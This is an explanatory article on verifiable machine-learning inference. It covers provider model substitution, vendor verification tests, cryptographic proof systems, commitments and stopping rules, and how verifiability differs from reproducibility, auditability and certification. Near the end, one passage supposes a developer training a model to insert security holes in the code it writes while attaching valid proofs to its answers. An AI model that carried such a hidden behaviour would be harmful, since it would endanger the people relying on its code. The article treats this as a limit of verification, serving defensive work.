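# Verifiable Machine-Learning Inference: How a Third Party Can Check That an Output Came from a Given Model and Input

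## What it means to check a claimed model output

Verifiable inference is the study of how to check that an output came from the machine-learning model and input that the model's operator names. Inference means running a trained model. Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send a prompt to a company that runs the model, often through an application programming interface (API), and receive text back. The company states which model produced the text and bills for that model, but the customer has little evidence beyond the company's word.

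The claim is that y = f(m, x), where y is the output, x is the input, m is the model, and f is the procedure that runs m on x. The model consists of its architecture and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The provider runs the model and makes the claim; when it also produces a proof, cryptographers call it the prover. The verifier checks the claim, and may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or any other outsider. The model's developer can be a separate company, because some developers publish their weights and let other firms host them.

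A claim about where an output came from can be false even when the provider is honest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions a routing service that swaps in another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the tokens on their way to the user. Anthropic sees uses for proofs of inference in consumer products, internal security, and checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

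### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. One run of the network over a sequence of tokens, a forward pass, gives every entry in the vocabulary a score as the possible next token. These scores are the logits. If token i has logit ℓᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T),

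where T is a setting named temperature. A low T piles the probability onto the top few tokens and a high T spreads it out.

The simplest way to choose a token is greedy decoding, which takes the one with the highest logit. Most services instead sample a token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding all but the k most likely tokens (top-k) or all but the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a set threshold (top-p). The randomness comes from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking inference by re-running it, describes the method that most serving software uses, the Gumbel-Max trick. The seed fixes one noise value gᵢ for each token, and the software picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

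Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and T is 1. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and greedy decoding would pick the first. If the seed produces noise of −0.3, 1.2 and 0.4, adding it to the logits gives 1.7, 2.2 and 0.4, so the software picks the second token. Anyone with the same logits and seed will pick it too. The equation y = f(m, x) therefore still holds with sampling, as long as x includes the seed and sampling settings as well as the prompt. Without the seed, y is one of many outputs the model could have given.

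The software then appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the step. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, one after another, because each pass needs the token before it. Existing text is faster to process because the network can work on all its positions in parallel, in a single pass called prefill that yields the logits for every position. Karvonen and colleagues report that prefill has three to five times the throughput of token-by-token generation. A verifier who holds the weights can therefore feed in the prompt and the claimed answer together, and compare each token of the answer with the one that the verifier's own copy of the model would have chosen.

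### Why the text does not show which model produced it

Almost any answer from one language model could also have come from another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it model substitution when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The substitute might be the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 instead of the 405-billion one, or a quantized copy, with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds other savings that a client cannot see: skipped layers, a shortened context, a cheaper hidden system prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, or a stored answer to a similar earlier request.

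Testing many answers together detects a substituted model better than examining one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that scores how surprising each answer is under the advertised model, adjusts for an unknown temperature, and counts the answers that remain odd. In simulations, providers sent a tenth of their requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings, and it flagged no ordinary honest provider more than 6.9% of the time. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test never caught it. Doubling the number of requests made no difference, and raising the substituted share to a quarter increased detection only to 7%. The auditor also needs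 the advertised model's weights to compute the scores, so the method can't be used for closed models. The result applies to a batch of answers and doesn't establish whether any particular answer came from the advertised model.

Two incidents in 2025 gave the matter some urgency. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published the weights of its model Kimi K2, which many vendors then hosted. Moonshot AI wrote in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that performance was inconsistent across vendors and that there was no easy way to check it. Users had complained most about tool calls, the structured outputs that trigger outside software such as a web search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests vendors on 4,000 requests and compares whether the vendor's model and the official model ended each one in a tool call. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the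 vendor's tool calls that the official model also made and the share of the official model's tool calls that the vendor's model also made.

A low similarity score is a reason to look closer at a vendor, but it is poor evidence of fraud. Karvonen and colleagues, citing Moonshot, report that some vendors reached a similarity of only 61 to 72%. Even the official service does not match itself perfectly. When Moonshot re-ran its own API, the average was 76% for the "Thinking" version of K2 and 84% for the September release, and it set the pass marks at 73 and 80%. In its results of November 15, 2025, two vendors fell below the pass mark on each version. The lowest score was 50.6%, and one vendor's copy made 3,657 tool calls where the official model made 1,958. Moonshot AI wrote in a later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the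 odd benchmark scores that users had reported.

In the other incident, the provider was misled along with its users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the service behind its Claude models. One affected the top-k step on Google's TPU chips. Some parts of the program used 16-bit arithmetic and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and an approximate top-k routine sometimes dropped the most likely token. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, dates the problem from August 26 to September 5 for Haiku 3.5 and some requests to Sonnet 4. Opus 3 was fixed on September 12. (A separate fault caused the Thai and Chinese characters that appeared in English answers, though Karvonen and colleagues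 also attribute those to this bug.) Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The postmortem, quoted at length on the blog of software developer Willison (2025), admits that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". In terms of the equation, m was the right model but f was wrong, so a check on the weights alone would have passed.

### Running it again

A third party often can't check an output by running the model again and comparing the results, partly because this can take too much hardware and time. A customer with enough of both to repeat every request would hardly need the provider. Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta, has 400.7 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 200 gigabytes even at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Moonshot's full set of vendor tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with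 eight GPUs each.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because a developer that has spent heavily on training will not give customers its weights, and it may also want to hide its system prompt and the model's intermediate reasoning. Re-running methods work well, as Song points out, for a verifier who has the weights, the full context and the sampling seed, but the client of a closed model has none of these.

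Even a verifier with everything needed to rerun the model may get a different output. Computers round when they add, the order of the additions affects the rounding, and that order can change with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model ran the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token without random sampling, and produced 80 different outputs. An exact comparison would have wrongly flagged an honest provider. Verifiers can tolerate small differences, but any tolerance also gives a dishonest provider room to cut corners. Reproducibility is therefore a separate requirement from verifiability, though the two depend on each other.

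### What a good check has to guarantee

Checking a computation can take far fewer operations than performing it. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a classic example, a test for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a neural network. A provider claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier chooses a vector r, setting each entry to 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. For n = 4,096, multiplying A by B with the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million.

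Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest provider's claim. Freivalds's test always accepts a correct product, because if C = AB, then A(Br) = Cr for every vector r. Practical systems may allow rare failures. Song's target is that an honest service fails to produce a proof for at most one response in about a million.

Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim except with a small, stated probability. If even one entry of C is wrong, at least half of all possible vectors r expose the error, so the chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million. The strength of such a guarantee also depends on what counts as a false claim. Song's design bounds the chance of a wrongful acceptance at 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, but at the default settings this bound applies only when at least half of the computational work or at least half of the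 generated tokens broke the rules, so a provider that skips a little less than half can pass every time.

A verifier is efficient if checking a computation takes much less work than running it. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a proof system, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. Song's similarly named project is independent of it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a proof for one request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checks it in about 17 seconds without a GPU. Making the proof takes the provider 70 to 95 times the GPU time of normal inference.

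A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without necessarily revealing them, so that nobody can later claim that it stands for different data. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives the usual example, in which the provider publishes a cryptographic hash of its model's parameters and then sends a proof with each answer. Without a commitment, the provider could use any model as the m in the equation and change it at any time.

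A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. With one, a provider can prove that the committed weights produced an answer while keeping the weights secret, as FlashProve does. *Sable* (2026) describes another proof system for language models, which lacks this property. Each of its main proofs discloses a little about the values inside the computation, and a version that reopened the committed weights every time would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. The paper therefore proposes the system for auditing models whose weights are already public.

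### Where the idea came from

The general problem is older than language models. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed how to write out the record of a long computation so that a checker only has to read a few randomly chosen places. If the input is in a suitable error-correcting code, the checker's time grows with a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. They imagined a single reliable PC monitoring many supercomputers running untrustworthy software. Earlier work on interactive proofs, in which a verifier puts random questions to a prover, had often allowed the prover unlimited computing power. In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum described a prover whose work is polynomial in the size of the original computation. Their verifier's work is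 nearly proportional to the length of the input plus the number of successive layers in the calculation. This suits neural networks well, because they have few layers and many operations in each.

Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno named and formally defined verifiable computing in 2010. In their scheme, a client does a large one-time computation to prepare a function, then sends a worker an encoded input and gets back an encoded output, which decodes either to the right answer or to a rejection. The preparation saves work only over many inputs, and the scheme relied on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data that was very slow. In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described refereed delegation, which takes less computation. The client gives the same job to two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. If their answers differ,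 the client uses binary search to find the first step on which they disagree, then carries out that step itself. For a computation of a billion steps, the search takes about thirty rounds. The method doesn't help customers of a closed model that only one company runs, because they have no independent second server to give the job to.

All this work assumed that the function has one exact answer. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's referee would rule against an honest server whose chip rounded a single sum differently, just as it would against a server that had lied.

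## Four separate demands: verifiability, reproducibility, auditability and certifiability

A referee who compares two servers' results tests whether they agree (reproducibility), but the client wants to know whether the result is correct (verifiability). Customers and regulators also ask whether anyone can investigate an answer months later (auditability) and whether the model is fit for its job (certifiability). These questions need different evidence, often from different parties, and a provider can satisfy one demand while failing the rest.

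### Verifiability

Verifiability means that a checker can decide, at acceptable cost and with a known chance of error, whether y = f(m, x). The check is a test

V(c, x, y, π) = accept or reject,

where c is the commitment to the model m, and π is the evidence that the provider sends along with the output. With error rates α and β, the conditions on a good check become:

- Completeness: if y = f(m, x) and the provider follows the procedure, V accepts with probability at least 1 − α.
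- Soundness: if y ≠ f(m, x), a cheating provider with realistic computing power gets V to accept with probability at most β.
- Bounded cost: V takes far less work than f.

For Freivalds's matrix test, α is zero, β is one half for each random vector, and π is empty because the verifier already has all three matrices. In general, anyone who holds c, x and y can be the verifier, and can run the test years later if somebody has kept π.

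In *Sable*, the proof system for models with public weights, the claim covers the prompt, the generated tokens, the commitment c, the sampling settings and a random number that the client chooses. A hash of that number and the other settings produces the sampling seed, so the provider can't try different seeds until the model gives a convenient answer. The claim also fixes when an answer may stop, because otherwise every shortened version of a correct answer would pass too. The client has to see the whole token sequence, including any system prompt, because a proof about a longer, partly hidden prompt proves a different claim. The client also has to get c from a public registry or calculate it independently, and never take it from the server being checked.

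For the three models in the paper, V takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. The soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so a provider that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes searching for a false proof that V would accept would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion. Completeness fails on some inputs because an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, which leaves the function without a defined output and even an honest provider without a result to prove.

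### Reproducibility

Reproducibility means that running the same model on the same input again gives the same output, bit for bit or within a stated tolerance. How much this promises depends on what may change between the runs. An execution contract is the full statement of how a computer does the arithmetic: the number formats, the rounding, the order of summation, the hardware, and the kernels, which are the small programs that run on the chip. Let E be a set of such contracts, and let yₑ be the output of a run under contract e. The model is reproducible over E, within a tolerance δ, if

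d(yₑ, yₑ′) ≤ δ

for any two runs under contracts e and e′ in E, where d measures the distance between outputs. Setting δ to zero demands identical bits. The two contracts may be the same one, and agreement can fail even then if the contract leaves something open, such as which other requests the server processes at the same moment.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a program called tritify that runs neural networks entirely in whole-number arithmetic. A small Qwen model gave identical logits on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server chip, so δ is zero over those two contracts. On the same 512-token test, the floating-point version of the model gave the same most likely next token as the integer version at 509 positions, and its logits differed by up to 0.21. Reproducibility is therefore no longer exact if E includes the floating-point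 version. The integer result holds only for a fixed schedule, because the program scales its numbers by the largest value present, so a different batch of requests can change the rounding.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report on how states could monitor one another's AI systems, lists six obstacles to exact agreement between outputs, apart from fixing the model and its inputs, and offers a fairly simple remedy for each. Other researchers accept some differences but limit their size. In *TAO* (2025), an output counts as correct if it stays within a tolerance that the rules of floating-point arithmetic imply for each model and operation.

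The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, distinguishes "reproduced" results from "replicated" ones. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced when a different team obtains it, to a stated precision, with the original authors' materials, and as replicated when the team builds its own. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so older papers may use them in the opposite sense. Under the current definitions, a verifier who re-runs a provider's own weights is reproducing a result.

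Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, applies the term "reproducibility" to training a model. Software developers call a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical program, and Hatta wants the same for training. That is much harder than repeating an inference. Even if a developer publishes everything the most demanding openness framework asks for, including raw training data, it can't be sure that someone else would get identical weights.

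Reproducibility can make an output verifiable for anyone able to run the model. With deterministic execution, *EigenAI* (2026) reduces verification to an equality check on two byte strings, and describes the check as sound and complete. The comparison takes almost no time, but somebody has to run the model again to obtain the second string. For that party, V takes as much computation as f, and anyone else has to trust that party's result.

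### Auditability

An audit examines what has already been done. The current International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as an independent, documented search for objective evidence, followed by a judgment of how far the subject meets given criteria. The standard covers how an organization runs its affairs, and individual outputs of a computer system serve only as evidence. Auditability also mostly concerns process in aviation and other safety-critical industries. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, defines it as the extent to which an independent party can examine how a team developed and verified a system.

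Auditable inference requires that enough trustworthy evidence survives, and is accessible, for an independent party to examine past outputs. The auditor might be an outside firm, a court's expert or a government agency, working weeks or years after the event. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, because an auditor may be able to assess a system against a standard even if nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions. The paper's definition of auditability includes what other researchers call reviewability. Reviewability depends on documentation and access to system logs, and some laws require such logs.

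Auditors usually work from samples because they have limited time and money. If 1% of the stored answers break a rule, an auditor who examines 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That figure assumes the log is complete and accurate. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) points out that the organization that writes a server log also controls the system that could change it. A provider could delete the rule-breaking answers before the auditor arrives, and then no sample, however large, would reveal them. ISO asks that audit evidence be verifiable, and a log that only its author can vouch for does not meet that requirement.

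### Certifiability

Certifiability means that a third party can attest that a fixed model or system meets a stated requirement, and that others can tell what the attestation covers. The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard on demonstrating that requirements are met. It defines a third party more strictly than most writing on AI does, as a person or organization that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object being assessed. A customer who checks a provider is a second party, and so is a regulator that enforces consumer protection law. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls counts as a first party.

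Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, gives the standard's definition of attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. This assurance carries no legal guarantee by itself. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as any third-party attestation except accreditation, which is the approval of certifiers. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes an older wording that limited certification to products, processes, systems and persons. The 2020 standard also allows claims to be certified, so a certifier could in principle certify the single statement y = f(m, x). Few certifiers could keep up with a busy service this way, so it makes more sense to certify the model.

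A certifier can rely on how a team built a system or on what the system does. Delseny and colleagues call these process-based and property-based certification, and report that most current standards are process-based. The US Federal Aviation Administration has explored property-based certification. Its three "overarching properties" are that the intended functions are right, that the implementation performs them correctly, and that anything else in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. Neither approach gives a number like β for the chance that the certificate is wrong, which depends on the quality of the tests and of the certifier's judgment.

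| Demand | Question answered | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Is y what model m produces on input x? | Commitment to m, the full input, the output, and a proof or other evidence | The verifier, once the provider has sent it | The check concerns a different function from the one the customer cares about |
| Reproducibility | Does another run give the same output? | Weights, full input with seed, execution contract | The provider; anyone, if all of it is public | Server load or new hardware changes the rounding, and then the text |
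| Auditability | What happened in a past request, and did it follow the rules? | Complete records that nobody can quietly change | The provider, or an independent custodian | The provider edits or omits entries |
| Certifiability | Does this model meet a stated requirement? | Test results, development documents, the certifier's signed statement | The certifier and the provider; customers see the statement | The provider serves a different model |

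### Two professions, one word

Cryptographers and certification engineers mean different things by "verifiable". For a cryptographer, an output is verifiable if somebody can show that it is the correct result of a computation. Delseny and colleagues take their definition from ARP4754A, a guide to developing aircraft systems. It calls a system verifiable if an engineer can evaluate an implementation and establish whether it meets its requirements.

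Suppose a neural network has to warn pilots whenever a runway is too short to land on. An engineer wants to verify that it does so for every combination of weight, weather and runway it could meet. This is hard to establish because testing covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A cryptographic proof can show that, for one landing, the committed network produced "no warning" from the given sensor readings. This verification can succeed when the network has a dangerous flaw, which would make the engineer's verification fail. Even a flawless network doesn't protect pilots if somebody alters its output on the way to the cockpit.

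ISO/IEC defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets specified requirements, and a note extends this to claims about results already obtained. This definition covers both the cryptographer's sense, where the requirement is y = f(m, x), and the engineer's, where the requirement is a timely warning. The two senses differ in which requirement to check, so a buyer who reads "verifiable AI" in a brochure should ask exactly what the vendor offers to verify.

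Policy writers use "verifiable" in a third, looser sense. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge with evidence and arguments. A company's claim that it protects privacy might qualify, although no test could settle it with an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³.

"Certificate" is similarly ambiguous. In *Beyond Training* (2026), it means a cryptographic record that ties one output to its input, the model's weights and the protected hardware that ran it. *Beyond Training* found no vendor selling such records. An ISO-style certificate would instead state that the model meets some standard. Here, "certificate" always means a statement by a person or body that a model or system meets a requirement, and "hardware attestation" means a signed statement from a chip.

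### Meeting one demand without the others

A provider can prove an output that nobody could reproduce on the original system. *Sable* replaces a model with an integer version and proves that version's answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text. Once they choose different tokens in an answer, they generate the rest from different text. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a customer who re-ran the original could get a different answer, and the proof would still be valid. Song's design separates verifiability from reproducibility further. It keeps the provider's ordinary floating-point arithmetic and checks the rounding of each operation against a local rule, so two honest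 runs could produce different text and both pass.

A system can also be reproducible without being verifiable. If a company runs a closed model with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, its customers can send the same prompt a hundred times and get the same text each time. This shows that the company did the same thing each time, but not which model it ran, since a cheaper substitute would be equally consistent. Hatta notes that a vendor behind a remote interface can change the model without its users' knowledge. Outsiders need the weights, or evidence that stands in for them, before repeatability helps them. Karim also cautions that agreement among honest runs doesn't yet protect anyone from a dishonest server. That would require a rule for choosing which steps to check, a way to bind the server to its intermediate values, and a clear definition of what an attacker can do.

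An auditor may have complete records and still be unable to recompute an output. An insurer might use a language model to help decide claims and log every prompt, answer, model version and time. If a claimant sues two years later, an auditor can read what the model wrote and judge whether the insurer followed its own policy. To confirm that the named model wrote it, the auditor would have to run the request again, but the rounding in the original run may have depended on the other requests in the same batch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends repeating whole batches for this reason, which here would mean keeping other claimants' prompts as well. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes how a saved model can stay identical to the last byte while the libraries around it change, so a fingerprint of the file would match even though the output might not.

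Certification does not imply verifiability. Suppose a certifier tests one release of a medical chatbot and signs a statement that its dosage advice meets a standard. The provider then moves its customers to a newer release, or to a compressed copy that costs less to run. The certificate is still true of the tested model, but patients are now getting advice from a different one. They cannot tell this from the certificate unless something links it to the model that answers.

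Finally, a proof can show that a harmful model ran exactly as its maker intended. A developer could train a model to insert security holes in the programs it writes, publish a commitment to the weights, and attach a valid proof to every answer. V would correctly accept each proof. Dhekne acknowledges the same limit in Modelstamp, a tool that compares a saved model with a fingerprint from an earlier date. A model that was already malicious on that date still passes.

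Small changes to these examples produce the other combinations. If this developer and its customers delete every answer and proof each night, the answers were verifiable, and perhaps reproducible as well, but an auditor has nothing to examine. The insurer could keep an equally complete log for a model that nobody had certified. The chatbot could be certified even if its servers rarely give the same text twice and the company running it keeps no records.

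### Whether the answer is true

A provider could meet all four demands and still give a false or harmful answer. Karim split the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air across three machines and asked it for the capital of France. It answered "The capital of France is Paris," and a separate run on a single machine produced the same seven tokens, with matching fingerprints at all 46 layers. The fingerprints would also have matched if the model's weights had led it to answer Lyon. They confirm only the calculation, so the truth of the answer has to be checked separately.

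Auditors can find false answers by comparing old records with the facts, but the records don't make the answers true. Brundage and colleagues treat verifiable claims as one part of trustworthy development, along with things like a developer's values and what people can do when a system harms them. Certification comes closest to addressing truth because it can include a requirement for accuracy, but that requirement is normally for a rate. A certificate that a model answers 99% of test questions correctly doesn't establish whether a particular answer is correct.

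## Specifying the function and committing to the model

All four demands concern a function f, but the weights and the prompt leave much of f unspecified. Suppose two companies host the same open model, and a customer asks both which hotel to book in Lisbon. One company puts a hidden instruction before the question, and the other cuts answers off after 50 tokens. The answers will differ, although each company can truthfully say it ran the named model on the customer's prompt. Before anyone can check y = f(m, x), the parties have to write down everything else that affects the output.

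### The parts of the specification

A model takes numbers as input, so the specification starts with the tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbered tokens. A different revision might split a word into three tokens instead of two, which would change both the model's input and the bill of a customer who pays by the token. The tokenizer also has to keep ordinary text separate from control tokens, the vocabulary entries that mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. If typed text could become control tokens, a user could forge an instruction from the provider. Song's design therefore tokenizes control markers and ordinary text separately.

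The prompt template arranges the messages of a conversation and inserts the control markers. A provider that could change it freely might drop the oldest messages to save computation, and the customer would notice only that the model seemed forgetful. Many services also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer may never see. If the specification omits the system prompt, the provider can insert a sentence favoring a sponsor's hotels, or replace long instructions with short ones that require less computation.

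Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide this text but charge for it. If the specification covers only the visible answer, the provider can cut the reasoning short or bill for reasoning that never took place. Song numbers the generated tokens in one sequence across the hidden reasoning, visible text and requests to outside tools, and includes the token counts reported by the API in the public claim. This design doesn't try to prevent the model from producing shorter reasoning under the same instructions.

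A model with web search also reads whatever text the search tool returns. A provider could insert a fake search result, and the model would correctly compute an answer from false input. The specification can fix which text the model read, but showing that a search engine returned it requires separate evidence. Song leaves the truth of tool results out of scope.

If the specification doesn't fix the number format, a verifier could accept a 4-bit copy of the weights as the 16-bit original. The specification should also fix the other details of how the model must be run, because differences in rounding can change which token scores highest.

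If the specification leaves the sampling rule open, the provider can change the temperature. It can also misuse a common shortcut, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, by skipping the large model's check and serving the small model's text. The rule must also be exact in its details. In *Sable*, the software can never pick a token whose probability is below about 1/8,000 of the most likely token's. The first version of Song's rule has no top-k step, so it ignores Qwen3 models' default limit of 20 candidates. Both rules change the model's behavior slightly, and customers can see this because the published designs include the rules.

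The seed and the stopping rule complete the list.

### Three published versions of the claim

Karvonen and colleagues call the specification φ. It includes the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the temperature, the top-p and top-k settings, and the seed. The verifier knows φ and runs a statistical test on a batch of answers. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed φ and any differences come from harmless numerical noise, and the alternative is that the provider departed from φ in some way. To learn how much noise is harmless, the verifier first collects outputs from trusted machines, which can include several kinds of GPU. The shared seed makes the test strict. In their experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest typically had only two or three alternatives.

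In symbols, the claim in *Sable* is (C_W, policy, x, y, n_c), with C_W for the commitment to the weights, x and y for the prompt and the answer, and n_c for the client's random number. The policy contains the temperature, the stop tokens and the maximum length of an answer. The claim is true if there are weights W that meet three conditions:

- C_W is a commitment to W.
- Each token of y is the one that the integer model selects, given W, the seed, the prompt and the earlier tokens of y.
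- y obeys the stopping rule.

A separate published value fixes every constant outside the weights, such as the tables the integer model uses to look up exponentials. Without that value, a server could use the right weights with altered tables.

Song's version is designed for a closed commercial service. The configuration has fourteen parts, including the tokenizer, the templates, the hidden prompts and a secret key for sampling. A single value, model_id, commits the provider to all of them. The public claim lists the request, the response, the token counts, and random numbers from both sides. The provider keeps the hidden text as secret evidence for the proof.

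| Part | Karvonen and colleagues | *Sable* | Song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The verifier has a copy | Public, with a plain commitment | Secret, with a hiding commitment |
| Tokenizer | Not in the list | The client tokenizes the text itself | Part of the configuration |
| Hidden prompts and reasoning | The verifier needs the full input | Not allowed | Allowed; the proof covers them |
| Arithmetic | Named precision, with measured noise | Exact integers | The server's own formats, with a tolerance |
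| Seed | Shared with the verifier | Derived from the client's random number | Secret key and two random numbers |
| Stopping rule | Not in the list | Stop tokens and maximum length | Stop tokens, stop strings and token limit |

The strictest of these claims suits the fewest services. A company that wants to keep its system prompt secret can't use *Sable*. It can use Song's design, but its customers then learn only that it is using the system prompt it committed to, not whether that prompt favors a sponsor.

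### Choosing the seed

A provider that is free to choose the seed can try seeds until the model gives the answer it wants. Suppose that, at an ordinary temperature, the model answers the Lisbon question by recommending the sponsor's hotel 2% of the time. The provider will need to try about 50 seeds on average to get that recommendation. The equation y = f(m, x) holds for the seed it selects, so a verifier who checks the equation will find nothing wrong.

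The hashed seed in *Sable* prevents this. Its full formula is

r = SHA256(label ‖ n_c ‖ C_W ‖ SHA256(x) ‖ policy),

where ‖ means joining data end to end, the label is a fixed word, and SHA256 is a standard hash function. The client's number n_c is a nonce, a random value for one-time use, and is 256 bits long. The provider can't predict it, and once it arrives only one seed is valid for that prompt and policy.

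The provider could still report an error whenever it dislikes the seed, and wait for the customer to try again with a new nonce. In the hotel example it would have to fail about 49 times in a row, which few customers would put up with. *Sable* proposes that clients count the refusals for each prompt, or send a nonce only after the server has committed to answering. At temperature zero the seed has no effect and a new run would give the same answer, so the provider can safely reuse a stored answer and its proof for a repeated prompt.

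In Song's design, the client's nonce, of at least 128 bits, also stops the provider from answering a new request with an old response whose proof is still valid. The server adds its own random number so that a client can't learn about the secret logits by sending the same nonce repeatedly. (A counter would also change with each request, but it would let every client see how many requests the others were making.) Because the server's number is random, the provider can keep drawing new ones until it gets the answer it wants, which would take about 50 full generations for the sponsor's hotel. Song lists this among the attacks that the design does not prevent.

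### Why the claim needs a stopping rule

Suppose a model's full answer to a question about a medicine is "Take one tablet a day, but never with alcohol," and the provider sends only "Take one tablet a day." A language model chooses each token based only on the tokens before it, so the claim that every token is the one the model would have chosen is also true of the shortened answer.

For an answer of G tokens, *Sable* requires that none of the first G − 1 tokens is a stop token, and that the last one is a stop token unless G equals the maximum length. An answer cut short fails this check because it has no stop token and is below the maximum length. The rule also catches a provider that lets the model continue past a stop token to bill for more tokens. The claim has to include the maximum length, since a provider could otherwise cut an answer off after five tokens and then say that five was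 the limit.

Other systems do not detect truncation. *Sable* notes that Anthropic's FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as if it were a complete, shorter one. The test by Karvonen and colleagues scores the tokens that the provider sends, and a truncated answer contains no wrong tokens, so their verifier would need to check separately how the answer ended.

Customers of an API can often name their own stop strings, such as "END". These are harder to specify because a string might span two tokens or sit in the middle of one. Song's rule searches the bytes of the output and stops at the first match. When several reasons to stop coincide, the rule applies the token limit first, then the model's own stop tokens, then the customer's strings. An empty answer is valid only if the token limit left no room, an outside filter blocked the request under a published policy, or the client cancelled. Otherwise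 a provider could return nothing and prove that it had generated zero tokens correctly. The first implementation leaves out customers' stop strings.

### Committing to the weights with a Merkle tree

Most of the specification would fit in a small file, but the weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A provider could commit to them by hashing the whole file, but then a verifier who wanted to check one part would need all of it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the verifier check a part on its own. Let H be a hash function that turns data of any length into 32 bytes. With four blocks of weights, the provider builds the tree as follows:

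1. It divides the weights into blocks W₁, W₂, W₃ and W₄.
2. It hashes each block, which gives h₁ = H(W₁), h₂ = H(W₂), h₃ = H(W₃) and h₄ = H(W₄). These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
3. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes them again, so that h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).
4. It does the same with the two results and publishes the root, c = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

To show later that W₃ belongs to the committed weights, the provider sends W₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes W₃ to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with c. If the provider has changed even one number in W₃, the result won't match c unless the provider has found two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for a good hash function.

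The verifier needed two extra hashes for four blocks, and each doubling of the number of blocks adds only one more. If the 200 gigabytes of Llama 4 Maverick were split into about a million blocks of 190 kilobytes, the verifier would need twenty extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

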